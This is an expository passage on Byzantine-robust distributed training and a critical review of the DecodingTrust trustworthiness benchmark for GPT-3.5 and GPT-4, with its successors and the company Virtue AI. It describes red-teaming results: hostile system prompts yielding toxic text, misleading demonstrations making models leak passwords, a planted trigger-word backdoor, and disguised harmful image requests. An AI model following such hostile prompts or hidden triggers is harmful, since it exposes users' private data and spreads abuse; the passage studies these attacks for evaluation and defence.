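Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) applied a similar idea to federated learning in *FLTrust*. The server collects a small clean dataset, for example by paying people to label some images, and computes its own update from it. It then weights each participant's update by how closely its direction matches the server's, giving no weight to updates that point the opposite way, and rescales all updates to the length of its own. With fewer than 100 clean examples and 60% of participants malicious, a model for recognising handwritten digits had an error rate of 4%, the same as ordinary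 federated training with no attack. The attacks were designed for FLTrust, which made this a harder test than Zeno had faced. Cao and colleagues found that the method works as long as the server's data does not differ too much from the participants' data.

*H+* (2025) groups FLTrust with Zeno++ because both compare directions, and puts Zeno in a separate category. It says such comparisons can fail in very large models, because the similarity measure tends to zero as the number of parameters grows, even for honest participants.

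A server without clean data can use the workers' past behaviour. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) showed in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that the median and Krum can fail even when every worker is honest. In a dataset where half of the images belong to one class and a quarter to another, most gradients come from those two classes, and both rules discard the rest as outliers. The model then never learns the rare classes. They also proved that any rule that uses only the current round's gradients can be left with a lasting error, because small distortions look like noise and add up over time. This result doesn't seem to apply to Zeno, which also ignores past rounds but uses the server's data as well as the gradients.

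Their remedy is for each worker to send a running average of its gradients, which reduces the noise and exposes persistent distortions. The server then limits how far any one average can shift the result. This works only if the same workers stay faulty throughout. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) shows that the running averages can fail when the faulty workers change between rounds, which Zeno's failure model allows.

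Most theoretical work still assumes an honest majority. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) calls a trusted server a common assumption and assumes that fewer than half of the workers are faulty. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) also assumes that faulty workers are a minority, and finds that workers who can send anything harm a model's performance on new data more than workers who follow the procedure on corrupted data. Differences between honest participants also make it easier for faulty devices to mislead the server, according to *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (2025).

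Zeno is now a standard point of comparison. *On the Fragility of Contribution Score Computation in Federated Learning* (2025) uses it and Krum as its two well-known examples of fault-tolerant aggregation. But Zeno did badly when Molodtsov and colleagues trained a model to detect heart abnormalities from the records of five hospitals. Their score for detecting atrial fibrillation was 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that misses every case or flags everyone. Zeno scored 0.92 without an attack but between 0.01 and 0.16 under four kinds of attack. Their method, BANT, stayed at about 0.95. BANT weights each gradient by how much that gradient reduces the loss on the server's data, and takes earlier weights into account, so it does not need a value for b.

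These results come from the designers of a competing method. The server's 100 records also came from a public dataset outside the five hospitals, which violates Zeno's assumption that the server's data represents the whole. But BANT used the same kind of server data, and a hospital network might well have no better data. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026) describes Grad-BANT, a newer version of BANT that lets workers send compressed gradients but still relies on a trusted server with its own loss function.

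### Training language models with strangers

Scoring by loss has also been used to train large language models. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model over the internet, and anyone could join and earn digital tokens for useful contributions. Their system, Gauntlet, measures the loss before and after applying a participant's update, the same calculation as the first part of Zeno's score. They cite an earlier paper by Xie, Koyejo and Gupta but not Zeno, so they may have arrived at the score independently.

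The scores were too noisy to use directly. Validators, the machines that do the scoring, could check only five participants per round, and a participant's score could vary widely between rounds. Lidin and colleagues therefore turned the scores into long-term ratings, like those of chess players, and combined the updates of the 15 best participants. To catch people who copied others' work, they also gave each participant its own data and checked whether its update improved the model more on that data than on a random sample. The final model came within a point of a conventionally trained one on three benchmarks.

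In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used Gauntlet to train a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's older Llama 2 70B, though it did worse than Llama on several other tests. This shows that scoring by loss is practical at a large scale with open participation, but a successful run does not establish how many determined attackers the system could withstand.

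In their account of the smaller run, Lidin and colleagues acknowledged that some malicious behaviour might escape detection, and that a participant could do damage before its rating fell. They rescaled all updates to limit the harm any one could do, and considered many of the more sophisticated defences too slow or too resource-intensive. The system still relied on a trusted party, because although several validators scored the participants, the one with the most tokens at stake supplied the list of those whose updates counted.

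## DecodingTrust and the link with Bo Li's group

A language model can do well on a knowledge test like MMLU and still insult people, reveal private data or treat men and women differently. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for such problems.

### The authors

The paper has 19 authors. Eleven were at Illinois and four at Stanford, and the others were at Berkeley, the Center for AI Safety, Microsoft and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Boxin Wang and Bo Li, both of Illinois, are the corresponding authors. The paper marks seven people, all from Illinois, as lead authors. Koyejo is not among them and is listed third from last. The table of contents shows no statement of individual contributions, so there is no basis for crediting Koyejo with a particular part. Two of the other Stanford authors, Rylan Schaeffer and Sang Truong, are listed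 as PhD students in Koyejo's lab, Stanford Trustworthy AI Research.

An article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) credits the study to Koyejo and Li, with collaborators elsewhere. The author list suggests that Li's group did most of the work.

*DecodingTrust* won an Outstanding Paper Award in the datasets and benchmarks track at NeurIPS 2023. The project's website also lists a 2024 award from the US National Security Agency for the best scientific paper on cybersecurity.

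### Eight perspectives

Developers give a GPT model a system prompt, which sets its role and rules, and a user prompt, which contains the task. They can also include demonstrations, which are worked examples with answers. Wang and colleagues varied all three to see how the models behaved under ordinary and hostile conditions. They used fixed versions of the models, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and gpt-4-0314, so that OpenAI's updates would not affect the results. The tests used about 536,000 prompts per model and cost roughly $9,000 for GPT-4 and $500 for GPT-3.5.

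The researchers also tested six small open models, including Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat. Each score runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Perspective | What earns a high score | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Mild language even in the worst of 25 continuations of a prompt | 47 | 41 | 80 |
| Stereotype bias | Not agreeing with stereotypes about 24 groups | 87 | 77 | 98 |
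| Adversarial robustness | Correct answers about text that someone has altered to cause mistakes | 57 | 64 | 51 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Coping with unusual styles, unfamiliar examples and events after training | 74 | 88 | 76 |
| Adversarial demonstrations | Correct answers despite misleading worked examples | 81 | 78 | 56 |
| Privacy | Not revealing personal information | 70 | 66 | 97 |
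| Machine ethics | Telling wrong acts from acceptable ones | 86 | 77 | 41 |
| Fairness | Similar predictions for different groups | 78 | 64 | 100 |

Most DecodingTrust scores are averages over several tests. The toxicity score, for example, gives equal weight to results under an ordinary system prompt and a hostile one. The paper gives no total across the eight perspectives, and no model came first in all of them. It describes GPT-4 as the best model on adversarial demonstrations, but GPT-3.5 is ahead in the paper's own figures.

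### Fairness: guessing who earns more than $50,000

For the fairness tests, Wang and colleagues used Adult, a standard dataset that describes people by 14 attributes such as age, education and sex. They turned each record into a sentence and asked the model whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each test set had 200 people. The main measure was the demographic parity difference:

gap = |P(yes | man) − P(yes | woman)|

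P(yes | man) is the share of men for whom the model answers yes. It doesn't show whether the answers are right, so the researchers also compared true and false positive rates. This comparison is closer to the group fairness in the Illinois work.

They also varied the people in the test. Base rate parity is the share of high earners among the men minus the share among the women. At 0, high earners are equally common in both groups. At 1, every man is a high earner and no woman is. Wang and colleagues reported these results without demonstrations:

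| Base rate parity | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-3.5 gap | GPT-4 accuracy | GPT-4 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.5% | 0.17 | 72.5% | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 68.5% | 0.31 | 78.5% | 0.47 |
| 1 | 73.0% | 0.46 | 85.5% | 0.71 |

The first row is the best evidence of bias. Men and women were equally likely to be high earners, but GPT-4's rate of yes answers differed by 21 percentage points between them. The men and women may still have differed in other ways, such as occupation or working hours. The difference between the two models is also small for a test of 200 people.

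The researchers inferred a trade-off between accuracy and fairness from the other rows. The last row doesn't support this, because perfect predictions there would be yes for every man and no for every woman, which gives a gap of 1. With equal numbers of men and women, accuracy in that test is (1 + gap)/2. The reported figures fit exactly, since (1 + 0.71)/2 is 85.5% and (1 + 0.46)/2 is 73%. GPT-4's larger gap in that row therefore only reflects its higher accuracy.

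The experiment with unbalanced demonstrations avoids this problem because high earners were equally common among the men and women tested. The researchers instead varied the balance of the 32 worked examples they gave the models. GPT-4's gap was 0.10 with balanced examples and 0.11 when the examples had a base rate parity of 0.5, but it rose to 0.28 when every man in the examples was a high earner and no woman was. GPT-3.5's gap across the same three sets was 0.033, 0.026 and 0.12. GPT-4's accuracy also rose, from 72% to 79%, so a developer who chose examples by accuracy alone would have picked the most biased set.

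In a test with a base rate parity of 0.5, balanced examples reduced GPT-4's gap to 0.38 with 16 examples and 0.30 with 32. The preprint compares these figures with a gap of 0.71 without examples, but 0.71 seems to come from the test with a parity of 1. The right comparison is probably 0.47, which makes the improvement much smaller.

### Privacy: emails, passwords and secrets

The first privacy test measured whether the models would reveal email addresses from their training data. Wang and colleagues used about 3,300 pairs of names and addresses from Enron Corporation emails, which they assumed both models had trained on. Given the text just before an address, GPT-3.5 completed at most 5.2% of the addresses correctly and GPT-4 at most 4.0%. Given a person's name along with five other people's names and addresses at the same email domain, GPT-4 got up to 48% right and GPT-3.5 up to 44%. When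 the examples came from other domains, both models got less than 1% right.

The researchers took this as evidence of memorization. Some correct answers may be guesses, because five addresses from one company show how that company forms addresses from names. The researchers excluded addresses at Enron's domain, which follow a known pattern, but other companies have patterns too. The score also counts a correct domain as a leak, even in tests where the prompt supplied it.

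In the second test, the researchers put 18 kinds of personal information, such as phone numbers and passwords, into a conversation and used the system prompt to tell the model to protect them. GPT-3.5 revealed several kinds when asked, and GPT-4 revealed none. But after three demonstrations in which an assistant gave such information away, both models revealed every kind.

In the third test, the researchers told the model private news about someone, such as a divorce or bankruptcy, using one of 17 phrases that signal privacy. They then asked whether it could tell another person. GPT-4 sometimes passed the news on if told "confidentially" but not if told "in confidence". It also sometimes took the question as a request to deliver the message. When the researchers asked instead whether it was appropriate to tell the other person, neither model leaked anything.

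GPT-4 therefore scored higher than GPT-3.5 on the personal information in conversations (73 against 52) but lower on secrets (48 against 75) and Enron addresses (77 against 84). The overall privacy scores, 66 for GPT-4 and 70 for GPT-3.5, don't show these differences. The paper describes a weighted average of the three tests, with weights of 0.4 for the addresses and 0.3 for each of the others, but its totals match a plain average, and GPT-3.5 scores higher under both methods.

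### Why GPT-4 was easier to mislead

DecodingTrust's main finding was that GPT-4 usually did better on standard tests but was easier to manipulate with misleading instructions or examples. This was clear in the ethics tests, where each model had to say whether acts in short descriptions were wrong.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, no examples | 92.7% | 96.1% |
| Correct judgements, with examples | 95.0% | 97.8% |
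| Wrong acts recognized despite misleading instructions | 80.1% | 45.5% |
| Wrong acts recognized despite added excuses | 77.7% | 67.0% |
| Average (the ethics score) | 86.4 | 76.6 |

GPT-4 would have the higher score only if the two standard tests made up about 88% of the weight. The scores weight hostile conditions heavily, which also explains why GPT-3.5 is ahead on six of the eight perspectives even though the paper concludes that GPT-4 is generally better. The standard tests matter more for a company whose own staff write all the prompts than for a public chatbot, which some people will try to mislead.

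With an ordinary system prompt, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 for about a third of the provocative prompts, compared with all of them for the older GPT-3. With a hostile system prompt, that share rose to 98% for GPT-3.5 and 100% for GPT-4, and even harmless user prompts did not prevent toxic output.

Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 is "potentially" more vulnerable because it follows instructions more precisely. Their best evidence comes from an experiment with a trigger word. They gave the models worked examples in which text with the trigger always had the same label, then checked whether the models applied that label whenever the trigger appeared. In the weakest version, GPT-4 did so 11% of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 17% of the time. When the researchers also stated the rule in the instructions, the rates rose to 100% for GPT-4 and 35% for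 GPT-3.5. GPT-4 still classified ordinary text with 95% accuracy, so it was following both the real task and the planted rule. The explanation also fits the second privacy test, where following instructions precisely made GPT-4 safer.

That explanation does not account for every result. The excuses in the ethics test, such as a claim that the act was accidental, contained no instructions, but they misled GPT-4 more than GPT-3.5. One vaguely worded instruction misled GPT-3.5 more, causing it to miss 33% of wrong acts, while GPT-4 missed only 14%. OpenAI had not published the details of either model's training, so the researchers could not trace the cause.

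### Whether the scores measure what they name

The main objection to a benchmark like this is that its scores may not measure the properties they are named after. The clearest case is the fairness score, which is 100 × (1 − the average gap). The average includes tests in which men actually earned more than women, so a model that predicted every income correctly would score about 67, well below GPT-3.5. Four of the six small open models scored exactly 100, which a model can do by giving everyone the same answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that a high fairness score also indicates a weaker ability to predict.

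The ethics score has a similar problem. Some of the added excuses say that the harmful act was an accident or never happened, yet the test counts "not wrong" as a mistake, even though many people would give the same answer. The toxicity score depends on Perspective API, an automated rater with known imperfections and possible demographic biases, though the researchers cite studies in which it generally agrees with human judgements.

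Wang and colleagues accepted that toxicity, bias, ethics and fairness are partly subjective, and left comparing their measures with human judgement to later work. A stronger defence is that many of the individual experiments are informative even if the combined scores are not. A model that reveals passwords after seeing three bad examples has a security problem, whatever the privacy score means. The experiment with unbalanced examples also keeps the test fixed and changes only what the model sees first. These results are useful for finding and fixing faults, but the combined scores are a much weaker basis for choosing between models.

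### Successors since 2023

DecodingTrust's scores are now historical because they describe models from March 2023. The researchers warned that model updates would make their results outdated. They also warned that developers could train models to pass the published prompts, so they planned to keep newly generated prompts private. In their slides for NeurIPS 2023, Wang and colleagues listed Amazon, Anthropic and two US national laboratories under collaborations and integrations.

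*From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a survey on trustworthy language models, describes DecodingTrust as one of the first holistic evaluations of proprietary models. It treats such benchmarks as snapshots in time. The survey also covers TrustLLM, a 2024 benchmark that tested more than a dozen models and added truthfulness, transparency and accountability.

*MMDT* (Multimodal DecodingTrust), by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), is a direct successor that tests models that create images from text or answer questions about images. Li co-wrote it without Koyejo. It covers safety, hallucination, fairness, privacy, adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution robustness. In one privacy test, GPT-4o identified the country in 98% of recent street photographs, the city in 60% and the ZIP code in 27%. All models averaged below 50% on the hallucination tests, which the researchers built from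 especially difficult cases.

MMDT also improves on some of the older measures. It has a score for "overkill fairness", which means sacrificing historical or factual accuracy to appear fair. The original fairness score could not detect this. For safety, MMDT measures how often a model accepts harmful requests separately from how often it produces harmful content. The image generator DALL·E 3 accepted 50% of openly harmful requests and 95% of disguised ones, but produced harmful images for only 12% and 11%. Counting only refusals would have made the disguised requests look far more dangerous than the open ones.

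*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) applies the DecodingTrust name to AI agents, which use software to take actions as well as answer questions. It places agents in simulated environments, where another AI agent searches for successful attacks. The paper reports that agents are vulnerable to attacks that combine several parts, and that some failures come from the software around the model. It concludes that existing safeguards are insufficient for real-world use.

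### Virtue AI and the move to Meta

Li and Koyejo co-founded Virtue AI after DecodingTrust. Li had also taken a post at the University of Chicago, and the MMDT paper lists both Chicago and Illinois. *Virtue AI*, a page by the investor Lightspeed, dates the company to 2024 and lists Li as chief executive and Koyejo as chief responsible AI officer. The other founders are Dawn Song, another DecodingTrust author, and Carlos Guestrin, according to Axios' *Virtue AI scores $30M funding to keep AI secure* (2025). The company sells automated red-teaming, which attacks a customer's AI system to find its weaknesses. It also sells protections for agents and filters that block unwanted outputs.

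Virtue AI gives its founders a commercial interest in safety testing, since evidence that models are unsafe can help sell its products. DecodingTrust came out before the company existed, but Virtue AI helped fund the 2026 agent platform. That funding is a good reason to want other groups to repeat the platform's results, though it doesn't mean the results are wrong.

Li told Stanford HAI that risk assessments should come from "a trusted third party, not only the company itself". Three of Virtue AI's founders, Li, Song and Koyejo, have since moved to Meta, which develops its own models. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported in June that they were joining Meta Superintelligence Labs with other members of the Virtue AI team, on undisclosed terms. Koyejo was to report to Rob Fergus, head of Meta's fundamental AI research lab, and Li and Song to the Meta executive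 Nat Friedman.
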